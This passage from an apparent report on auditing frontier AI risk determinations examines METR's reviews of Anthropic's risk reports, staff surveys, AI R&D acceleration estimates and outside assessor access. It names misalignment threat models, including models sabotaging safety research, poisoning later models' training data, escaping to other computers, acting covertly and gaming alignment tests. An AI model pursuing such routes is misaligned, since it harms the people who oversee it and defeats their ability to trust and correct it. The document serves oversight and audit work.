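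METR rated this miscount a significant issue in its original review, then removed the criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the statement. METR recommends that readers use the original review, which covers the report as Anthropic first published it. The update also drops a smaller complaint. Anthropic had asked staff to assume "modest" scaffolding improvements but left out that word when it reported the result, which made the finding sound slightly stronger than it was.

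METR considered the follow-ups themselves a minor issue. Staff may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to suspect strong pressure here, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

Whom Anthropic contacted may matter more than what was said. Anthropic checked only the answers that implied a more capable model. If any of the other 11 people had mistakenly answered about a harder threshold, nobody would have found out. Regrading only the passes in an evaluation has the same problem, because corrections can only lower the score. Anthropic could have avoided this by asking all 16 people the same follow-up question.

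The form may also have encouraged low estimates. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and stated at the top that it was a main input into ruling in or out ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards. The main question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it reasonable to mention the survey's purpose, but suspected that this wording could lead staff to understate what the model could do.

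### Why "under 50%" doesn't mean "very low"

METR's main criticism of the survey was that one answer covered everything from 0% to 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 45%, they would have chosen the same answer as if they had put it at 0.1%, so the survey can't show that the chance is very low.

A larger survey with the same options would have the same problem, since a thousand answers of "under 50%" would still allow an average estimate of 45%. Multiplying the answers together doesn't help either. Sixteen fair coins all come up heads only about once in 65,000 tries because the tosses are independent, but these 16 people were all judging the same model and could all be wrong together.

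A larger sample would give a better estimate of how opinion at Anthropic was divided. Five of the 16 (31%) first chose a higher answer. If the 16 had been a random sample of technical staff, the 95% confidence interval for that share would be about 11% to 59%. After the follow-ups, none of the 15 who answered thought the model was likely to reach the threshold, which would put the upper limit at 18% under the same assumption. But the share of staff who think the model is likely to reach the threshold isn't the probability that it will.

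Anthropic had some room for error, because it needed to rule out a catastrophe, which is much less likely than a model replacing a junior (L4) researcher. Suppose there was a 40% chance that the model could replace an L4, one in ten such models could automate all of Anthropic's research, and one in ten of those would cause a catastrophe. The overall risk would be 0.4%, which might count as "very low" depending on what the phrase means. Anthropic could have argued this way, but it attributed the low risk to the model's limited capabilities and gave no estimates for the later steps, so its argument depended on whether the model could replace an L4.

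METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, more neutral wording, and a description of how much each person had used the model. These changes would show more clearly what staff believed, but a reviewer would still have little reason to trust the estimates, even if all 16 respondents had written "1%". METR's randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity left it doubtful that people judge such effects well. It especially doubted that staff who had barely used a model could estimate the most anyone might get out of it.

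### How METR accepted the conclusion

METR rated each of Anthropic's main claims in three ways. "Analytical rigor" is about whether the reasoning supports the claim. "Adequacy of information" is about whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps that it could easily have filled. "Agreement" is about whether METR believes the claim, using any evidence it has, including evidence from outside the report. The updated review gives these ratings:

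| Anthropic's claim, in brief | Rigour | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
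| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Agrees |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its risk reports must cover more | Sufficient | Not rated | Agrees |

In the first three rows, METR agreed with Anthropic's premise and conclusion but was unsure that the conclusion followed from the premise. It objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of the research, progress could become far faster and bring the same dangers as full automation.

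Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry already allowed for this. They describe a model that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 did not meet this description either, but almost all of its evidence was about automation. Its only direct evidence on acceleration came from tracking how fast its models improved, and it had low confidence in that tracking.

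METR also wanted an argument for treating AI research as an early proxy for other fields. It thought Anthropic was probably right that AI research would be automated before fields such as weapons research, but Anthropic offered no comparison between fields, and METR lacked the expertise to make one.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Its agreement depended on two of the auditor's three ways of testing an estimate. It compared the conclusion with an independent estimate, from its own tests of Opus 4.6 on software tasks, and with later events, since nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of science in the months of public use since February. The third way, testing how the developer reached its estimate, exposed the flaws in the survey. Anthropic also gave METR some private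 evidence that pointed towards lower risk, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR didn't consider this sufficient without the outside evidence.

Both kinds of outside evidence are better at ruling out full automation than acceleration. If a publicly available model could replace whole research teams, somebody would probably have noticed within a few months, but a model that made one company's researchers 50% faster could easily go unnoticed by the public. METR's software tasks also test well-defined work, whereas Anthropic's staff said the model struggled most with ambiguous projects.

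Public use of the model can't justify the February determination either, because it hadn't happened yet. It suggests that Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6, but not that Anthropic had enough evidence to be confident when it decided. This matters for the next model, because a weak method can give the right answer for a model well short of the threshold and then fail for one close to it.

METR calls an issue "significant" if it creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't affect the report's key conclusion, and "critical" if it is severe enough to make METR disagree with that conclusion. METR rated no issues critical. But it said that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if Anthropic hadn't provided enough. The survey would have been the same in either case, so a "significant" rating reflects what METR knew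 from elsewhere as well as how good Anthropic's argument was.

METR began the review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, and delivered both versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which METR's conclusions didn't cover.

### A new threshold in August

Anthropic changed the threshold between its two risk reports. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes to its safety framework. SiliconANGLE quotes part of the new wording, "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". METR calls this an early warning threshold. Unlike the February test, it can apply to a company whose researchers still make all the important decisions but work much faster with AI.

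Anthropic determined that, with its models as of 15 July, it had not reached this threshold, though it was less confident than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of the dispute, says that in the public version of the report Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI but put it at less than double. In a private version that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

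In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Using figures in the private report, as Brinsa describes, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

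METR's wording seems better, because a speedup of 1.97 is only 1.5% short of 2 and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and that Anthropic thought the true figure might be higher. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's broader complaint that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

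In its February determination, Anthropic ruled out the capability despite a score just above the cut-off. In August, an estimate just below the threshold supported its finding that the threshold hadn't been reached. Two close calls are too few to show bias, but a reviewer should keep a list of them.

### Eleven weeks of access

METR carried out its November review as part of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

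According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, which quotes METR's text at length, the evidence METR received included test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of code changes, and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed beforehand that excluded the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this acceleration met METR frequently and collected data for it. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

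The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. METR compared how fast the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The unreleased models affected this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Mowshowitz compares METR's 1.9 with an earlier estimate of about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's system cards, and attributes the increase to these models. He adds that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate. An outsider restricted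 to released models would have sampled from an incomplete list, much like a reviewer who doesn't know about discarded runs.

METR's overall judgement was less precise than the measurement. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. METR also reported substantial disagreement within the team. It wrote that a marked acceleration would have been surprising beforehand, which makes it less likely that METR just found what it expected. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

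METR identified several ways in which it could be wrong:

- The estimate could be too high because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. AECI also concentrates on tasks with answers that someone can verify, where models may be improving fastest.
- The estimate could be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

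METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought AI probably accounted for a majority of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. "A majority" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all, and outsiders can't narrow that range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

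METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Those changes are a good reason to be cautious about the conclusion and to give reviewers several months, since a shorter study might have ended with one of the earlier views.

### Twelve times as productive

According to the assessment, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model reported that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures came from informal polls on Slack and from interviews. METR considered the staff reports consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress, but hard to interpret.

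A twelvefold gain for individuals could produce a twofold gain for the company. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the other 45%. The whole job then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. The unaffected part might include waiting for experiments to run on a limited supply of computers. The staff estimates could also be too high.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what such a claim would mean if taken literally. An employee who is four times as productive with AI is worth as much as one who, without AI, does four hours' work in every hour, including time spent in meetings, writing and thinking. The post calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were having that large an effect. By the same reasoning, the later figure would require 12 hours' work in every hour.

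The February survey gives another reason to distrust these reports. Staff said then that Opus 4.6 had roughly doubled their productivity, but Anthropic's best estimate was that its models had been improving at a steady rate. By October the reported gain was six times as large, while the rate of progress METR measured was about twice the old one. The two staff figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is a median from a small survey and the other an average from informal polls and interviews. Even so, a reviewer who used staff estimates to decide whether the pace of research had doubled could have concluded months too early that it had.

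### Which disagreements are about facts?

Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x in the card. Six weeks later, METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's and METR's findings may both be right, although they seem to conflict.

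One reason is that "at least 1.5" doesn't exclude 2. Another is that METR's figure of 1.9 measures the whole acceleration, whatever caused it. To find out whether AI alone had doubled the pace, a reviewer would have to remove the other causes. As a simplification, suppose the causes add up, so that if the pace rises from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 1.54. The table repeats this calculation for METR's central estimate and both ends of its interval:

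| Total speedup | If AI caused 60% of the increase | If AI caused 80% | If AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| 1.9 | 1.54 | 1.72 | 1.90 |
| 2.8 | 2.08 | 2.44 | 2.80 |

At METR's central estimate, AI alone hasn't doubled the pace, even if it caused the entire increase, but at the top of the interval, it has doubled the pace in all three cases. METR's published numbers therefore neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's finding about AI.

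How fast the models are improving and how much of the increase AI caused are factual questions that better data could help answer. Anthropic and METR had similar estimates for the first. Anthropic's private estimate for July was just below 2, and METR's for October was about 2. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety framework, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

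The threshold can be read in more than one way, and more data wouldn't settle which reading is right. Taken alone, the wording SiliconANGLE quotes compares the current pace of progress with the pace before AI began to accelerate it, so the total speedup counts, including any part not caused by AI. If only AI's contribution counts, as in the system card's finding, the threshold is harder to meet. A requirement that the doubling be "sustained" makes it harder still, and somebody would have to decide how many months or models that takes.

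The speedup also depends on the baseline, which is Anthropic's rate of progress before AI began to help. If the baseline was 20% higher than the rate METR measured for the earlier period, the speedup falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. If AI was already helping before October 2025, the baseline was lower than the measured rate. A baseline 10% lower would raise the speedup to 2.1, which is over the threshold.

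Another question is how sure Anthropic has to be. METR found it "plausible" that the July models had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had privately used the same word about exceeding a factor of 2, but they drew different conclusions. Anthropic went by its central estimate. For biological and chemical weapons, it had earlier adopted stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it was "no longer comfortable ruling out" the need for them. By that standard, a plausible doubling would have been enough to treat the July models as over the threshold. An early warning is more useful too soon than too late, so there is a good case for using the cautious standard here too.

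Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than METR's review. She wrote that, based on her reading of her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's framework, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. She wrote this after the October findings, whereas METR's review concerned the July models, so three months of further progress may explain part of the difference.

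The change of threshold also affects the answer. METR understood in October that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". The October models would probably still not have met the February threshold of full automation, but the much less capable July models may already have met the August threshold.

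McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its safety framework. Another estimate of the speedup won't be enough to answer METR unless Anthropic also states which period it uses as the baseline, whether it counts causes other than AI, how long a doubling must last, and how likely a crossing must be before it treats the threshold as crossed.

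## When the deciding judgement was never written down

METR could argue with Anthropic about the pace of research because Anthropic had written down an estimate and its doubts about it. Elsewhere in the same August report, Anthropic raised its rating of a different risk from "very low" to "low" and explained why in only a few words. Nobody can repeat that decision from the report as they could repeat a score. A reviewer may still be able to test it, but the right test depends on why the fuller reasoning is missing.

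Sometimes the people who made the decision had reasons that nobody recorded. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, yet treated the model as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's advisory panel may have discussed that result and had a good answer to it. If so, its members could still explain that answer to a reviewer, though less reliably as the months pass.

In other cases the reasons were written down after the decision. A memo drafted a week later may describe the discussion faithfully, or it may give the best argument its author could find for a decision already made, and a reader may not be able to tell which. Keeping dated versions helps. METR (2026) received two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, from 11 February and 3 March, and published a separate review of each, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. Readers can therefore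 tell which criticisms apply to Anthropic's original argument.

An expert may also be unable to state all the grounds for an impression. An experienced loan officer can distrust a borrower whose papers are in order, and Anthropic's staff said that Opus 4.6 lacked "taste", which is hard to define. A reviewer can test such an expert without asking for reasons, for example by showing her 20 pairs of transcripts, each with one from a model that has a certain skill and one from a model that lacks it, and asking which is which. Someone who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. But this works only where the reviewer already knows the answers, and nobody has a set of past catastrophes and near-catastrophes for testing an expert's sense that a risk is "low".

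### A rating that changed by one word

The rating concerns misalignment, which roughly means that a model does things its developer would find clearly objectionable. The worry is that a misaligned model with access to an organisation's systems could do lasting damage on purpose. On his blog thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the eight routes to harm that Anthropic considers, including sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and escaping to run on other computers. Anthropic builds its case from eight claims, and Mowshowitz responded to each:

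| Anthropic's claim, in brief | Mowshowitz's view |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly | Probably true for now |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Reasonable, for catastrophic harm only |
| 3. Undetected severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely | Agrees, but doubts some of the arguments |
| 4. Expected harm from undetected severe misalignment in particular situations is low | Probably true, on weak arguments |
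| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or situation-specific misalignment | Sceptical of several steps |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent it if undetected misalignment is widespread | Disagrees |
| 7. The eight routes cover the threat well enough | Disagrees |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose is low | Puts the total at "low" or higher by itself |

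Anthropic wrote that the risk was "very low based on these claims", but that it rated the risk "low" out of caution, because of "increased uncertainty". By Anthropic's own account, the evidence could have supported either rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) connects the change in rating to recent cybersecurity incidents.

A modest loss of confidence in the claims can raise the estimated risk substantially. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% if the claims hold and 5% if they fail. If Anthropic is 95% confident in the claims, the overall risk is about 0.35%. At 85% confidence, it is about 0.84%, more than twice as high, even though the claims are still probably true. Anthropic also accepts that several other claims would fail if models had strong covert abilities, so losing a little confidence that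 models lack those abilities could matter a lot.

To check the change, a reviewer would need to know how confident Anthropic was before and after the incidents, and where it draws the line between the two words. The risk had already been rising within "very low". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called a similar risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's later report on Claude Mythos Preview called it very low but higher than for earlier models. Without a defined boundary, an outsider can't tell whether the August change was large, or small but enough to cross that boundary.

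As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic's eighth claim already rates one part of the risk "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. If "low" means the same thing in both places, Anthropic would have had to rate the total "low" even without the incidents it gave as its reason. A reviewer could therefore confirm the rating without knowing what led Anthropic to it.

### What METR could check from the report

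METR reviewed this part of the August report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say their review was "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

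Reviewers on those terms can test the argument by asking whether the rating follows from the claims, whether the claims fit together, and whether Anthropic has missed a route to harm that they know about from their own work. Any reader can find the difficulty with the eighth claim in the text. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarises METR's response to the risk report as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

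With only the report, METR couldn't test whether Anthropic had described its evidence accurately. It also couldn't find out when the rating changed, whether anyone had argued for keeping "very low", or whether the incidents had really determined the new rating.

METR also could not have recalculated the rating from the claims if the internal version, like the public one, stated them in words rather than numbers. Anthropic treats each part of the risk as the product of its probability, the harm if it happens, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. It claims that undetected, widespread misalignment is "very unlikely" and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work. One reader might take these words to mean 2% and 80%, which leaves a 0.4% chance of misalignment that safeguards don't stop. Another might take them to mean 10% and 55%, which leaves a 4.5% chance, about 11 times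 as high.

METR had far more private evidence for its November review of the section on automated research. It could also say publicly whether Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any findings depended heavily on redacted information. If someone at Anthropic wrote a revealing sentence about the misalignment rating in a message or an early draft, the October reviewers could not have seen it.

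### Can anyone sample a judgement?

A sceptic could use the August rating to argue that some determinations are beyond testing:

1. Sampling needs a population of records.
2. The weighing that settles a determination leaves no record.
3. A reviewer who judges the case afresh tests the reviewer's judgement, not the developer's.
4. Two competent judges can disagree without either being in error.

If all this is true, a reviewer can check the evidence that went into a determination but can't show that the determination was wrong.

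A developer's risk ratings are too few to sample. Anthropic, for example, has published only a handful. Reviewers could still test a rating in other ways, as auditors do with one-off estimates such as the cost of a lawsuit. They could also sample the many smaller judgements behind a rating. When an employee reads a worrying transcript and decides that it is harmless, a reviewer could ask someone else to judge the same transcript.

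It is less plausible that the weighing leaves no record, since people who make decisions send messages, comment on drafts and ask for extra tests. The edit history of Anthropic's report, if the company kept it, would show when "very low" became "low". If that was before anyone there knew about the incidents, the incidents can't have caused the change. The sceptic is still right about two things. These records show the order of events better than they show how much each fact counted, and an expert's unspoken impression may leave no trace.

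When discussing fresh judgements, the sceptic confuses the determination with the reasoning behind it. Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident that a developer's rating is right, and shows the evidence to six specialists who each get such questions right three times in four. If five of the six independently reject the rating, the reviewer should now be about 95% confident that it is wrong. If the six think so much alike that they amount to two independent opinions, both against the rating, the figure is only 69%. Fresh judgements can therefore count against the developer's answer, but they reveal much less about how the developer reached it. For example, Mowshowitz strongly agreed that the risk should be rated at least "low", despite rejecting two of Anthropic's eight claims and doubting parts of others.

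Competent judges do disagree, and whether that means one of them is wrong depends on how the scale is defined. If "low" covers a defined range of probabilities and two judges place the same risk in different ranges, at least one is mistaken, although both may have been careful. If "low" has no defined range, there may be no fact for them to be mistaken about, and the fault is in the scale. Either way, an auditor can reject an estimate outside the range that the evidence supports, even without knowing which figure inside the range is correct.

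An outsider can therefore still show that a determination was unreasonable, despite the sceptic's argument. But if the decision wasn't recorded, an outsider who arrives afterwards will struggle to establish the developer's actual reasons. Those reasons matter because the same people will probably reason the same way about the next model, which may be more dangerous.

### Six ways to recover the reasons

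A developer can write down a decision rule before testing. For the August rating, the rule might have been to raise the rating one level if an incident showed that a model had done serious harm without anyone at the company noticing. A reviewer could then apply the rule to the same facts and check whether it gave the same rating. The developer could also give the reviewer a cryptographic hash of the rule in advance, to prove later that nobody had altered it.

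Rules fail when something happens that nobody foresaw, and they may be too crude for evidence of many kinds. Developers can also change them. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He thinks developers should honour thresholds even when they feel a crossing shouldn't count. It may be more realistic to let a developer depart from its rule but require it to explain why. Anthropic's February determination went against its own cut-off of 0.6 on one set of research tasks, and readers could notice this only because the cut-off was already written down.

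Dated memos would capture reasons that people otherwise forget or improve in hindsight. The most useful memos would be short and written before the deciding meeting. Each person would give a probability, name the evidence that influenced them most, and say what would change their mind. The reviewer could then see whether the meeting changed anyone's view and whether the published reason appears in any memo. However, a memo's date shows only when it was written. Its author may already have known which answer the company wanted, or may have left out a reason that would look bad, such as a launch date.

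Recorded dissent shows a reviewer where a case is weakest. Bowman and colleagues published their pilot report alongside METR's review and an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, two of their colleagues. The August report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Mowshowitz notes that Claude shared one of his concerns, that Anthropic might be shaping its models to do well on the alignment tests it knows it will run. Claude is hardly an independent judge of an assessment of models like itself, but others can follow up the objection because it was recorded.

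The absence of dissent is harder to interpret, because people stay silent when they agree or when they are afraid. Dissent can also fail to change the conclusions. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in the report but leaves its conclusions unchanged. A developer could reduce this problem by answering each objection in writing and stating whether it changed the rating.

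Separate interviews can recover reasons that exist only in people's memories. The reviewer would speak to each decision-maker alone, soon after the decision, and ask what would have kept the rating at "very low". If five people gave five different answers, the published explanation would at best summarise several reasons. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* lists staff interviews among the information auditors should consider, alongside incident records and the results of internal tests. However, people who have read the official reason may come to remember it as their own, and interviews can't recover what an expert can't put into words.

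Former employees may be more candid. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and publicly criticised the industry's safety culture, as thezvi recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Someone who held that role may know which reasons were left out of the published reports. But people who resign in protest aren't a random sample of staff, so a reviewer would want to compare their accounts with those of people who stayed.

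A blind panel that receives the same file as the decision-makers, as in a noise audit, can show how much a rating depends on who makes it. To test Anthropic's stated reason, half the panel could get the evidence without the incidents and the other half could get all of it. If both halves gave much the same rating, the incidents probably didn't justify the change. With six people in each half, though, the panel would reliably detect only a shift larger than one and a half times the typical spread of opinion within each half. The panel would also lack whatever Anthropic's staff knew from using the models every day, and it is hard to find specialists who haven't already heard a published rating.

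The remaining option is for a reviewer to attend the meeting, hear the arguments that never reach the minutes, and see which ones change people's minds. This recovers more than any of the other methods, but the participants might settle the matter beforehand and stage the discussion for the reviewer. A reviewer who attends every month may also start to think like a colleague, or offer advice and end up reviewing a decision they helped to make.

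An internal auditor who reports to the board could attend decision meetings more easily than an outsider and with less risk of leaks, but the auditor's independence would be more open to doubt. According to the proposal for internal audit functions, audits of governance, which cover, for example, who may approve or override a release, are cheaper and less disruptive than audits of models, and their findings should stay valid for longer. Governance audits could establish whether the right people met and had the authority to refuse, though a properly run meeting can still reach a bad decision.

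### Records written for the auditor

One objection to most of these remedies is that people will write for the auditor. Employees who know that an outsider will read their memos will choose defensible phrases, leave out their doubts, and keep the real discussion unrecorded. The company might then have more records but less honest discussion than before.

This will certainly happen to some extent, which is a good reason to give more weight to records that people need for their work, such as requests for extra tests, bug reports and early drafts, than to essays written for review. If someone writes in a memo that everyone was worried about hidden abilities, but nobody asked for a test of them, the claim looks doubtful.

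Predictions are also harder to embellish than explanations. Decision-makers could record the chance that outside testers will get round a given safeguard within six months, or that a follow-up test will overturn a result. If someone gives each of 30 unrelated events a 10% chance, about three should happen. If nine or more happen, she has either been very unlucky (the odds are about 1 in 500) or is too optimistic. Her predictions can be checked against events even if she chose the numbers to please an auditor. This is only indirect evidence about her judgement of catastrophes, but it is more evidence than a polished explanation would provide.

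### What staff can tell an evaluator

Interviews help the public only if the reviewer can publish what people say. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, whose terms Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi. An Apollo team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

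There are sensible grounds for such a rule, since one employee can be mistaken and a company has a fair interest in correcting a false account before it is published. But the rule most limits what can be published about unrecorded judgements. Suppose three people tell Apollo that OpenAI ruled out a threshold mainly because one senior researcher felt sure about it. Without a memo or message to confirm this, Apollo could publish it only if OpenAI attested to it. Otherwise, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, which is a useful but vague warning.

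The rule may matter less in this first assessment, because Apollo can investigate most of its questions through training data, test results and logs. It will examine whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to subvert its safeguards, whether strong tests can draw out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. According to Mowshowitz, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and that is where unwritten reasons would matter most. He also says the assessors won't have access to OpenAI's internal Slack and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to.

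How freely staff speak also depends on what they think will happen to them if they do. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz reports that the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, and in an earlier post he described OpenAI as "feeling forced" to dismiss them. The three have since argued that the new terms for assessors make it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden and are a retreat from Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. One wrote that, in the week he left, he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why they needed to after that promise.

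Mowshowitz is a critic of OpenAI's safety culture and the three researchers have an obvious stake, so none of this settles whether the dismissals were fair. But even if the researchers broke a clear rule, colleagues who don't know exactly what the researchers shared may decide it's safest to tell evaluators very little. OpenAI could reduce that fear by writing down what employees may discuss with an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it. Without that assurance, a reviewer who hears the same careful answer from every employee can't tell whether they all agree or are being cautious.

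## What a reviewer can conclude and how far others can rely on it

After testing a risk determination, a reviewer may be able to report up to four conclusions: that the records are accurate, that the developer followed its stated procedure, that the evidence supports the determination, and that the determination is right. Each conclusion needs different tests. If a reviewer says only that they "verified" a determination, readers can't tell which conclusions they mean. For each conclusion, the table gives an example sentence, with invented details, that a reviewer could honestly write.

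| Conclusion | Tests that can justify it | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The records are accurate | Regrading a random sample; tracing runs from compute logs to the list of records | "We drew 59 transcripts at random, regraded them and found no errors, which puts the 95% upper limit on the grading error rate just under 5%." |
| The developer followed its procedure | Comparing dated records with the safety framework; interviewing the people who decided; rerunning tests with the developer's set-up | "The developer ran every test its framework requires and set its cut-offs before seeing the results. We did not assess whether they were the right tests or cut-offs." |
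| The evidence supports the determination | Reviewing the method; recalculating scores under other reasonable rules; giving a blind panel the same file | "On the evidence the developer had on 1 June, five of our six specialists would also have ruled out the capability. The sixth thought the testers had stopped too early." |
| The determination is right | Testing the model with the reviewer's own set-up; checking later events | "After ten days of our own tests, we put the chance that the model meets the threshold at about 10%. A better harness could raise that figure." |

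A determination can pass on one of these and fail on another. In the invented example of 500 attempts, many of the grades were wrong, yet the rule-out may have been right. METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, and reported both judgments. Conversely, a developer could test carefully and argue well, and someone could still draw out the ability it had ruled out a month later with a better harness.

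A reviewer can't confirm that a rating of "low" is right if "low" has no defined range. The reviewer could still write: "We put the chance of a catastrophe in the next year at between 0.1% and 1%. The developer hasn't told us whether it calls that low."

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that people should talk about "verifying" and "auditing" yet. She argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that somebody could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a capable system might try to undermine human control. This seems right for loss of control, which is her subject. Her objection is weaker for cybersecurity, where a tester can see whether an exploit works, and it hardly affects the conclusions about records and procedure.

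Conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions their findings depend on, and want the findings to lapse when those assumptions stop holding. METR's review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR published it 113 days later, on 5 November, when Anthropic already had newer models.

### How much the reviewer takes on trust

Most of these conclusions depend partly on the developer's honesty. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how heavily an audit relies on that honesty. The levels apply to the audit rather than the company, so an audit at a high AAL could still find a company unsafe.

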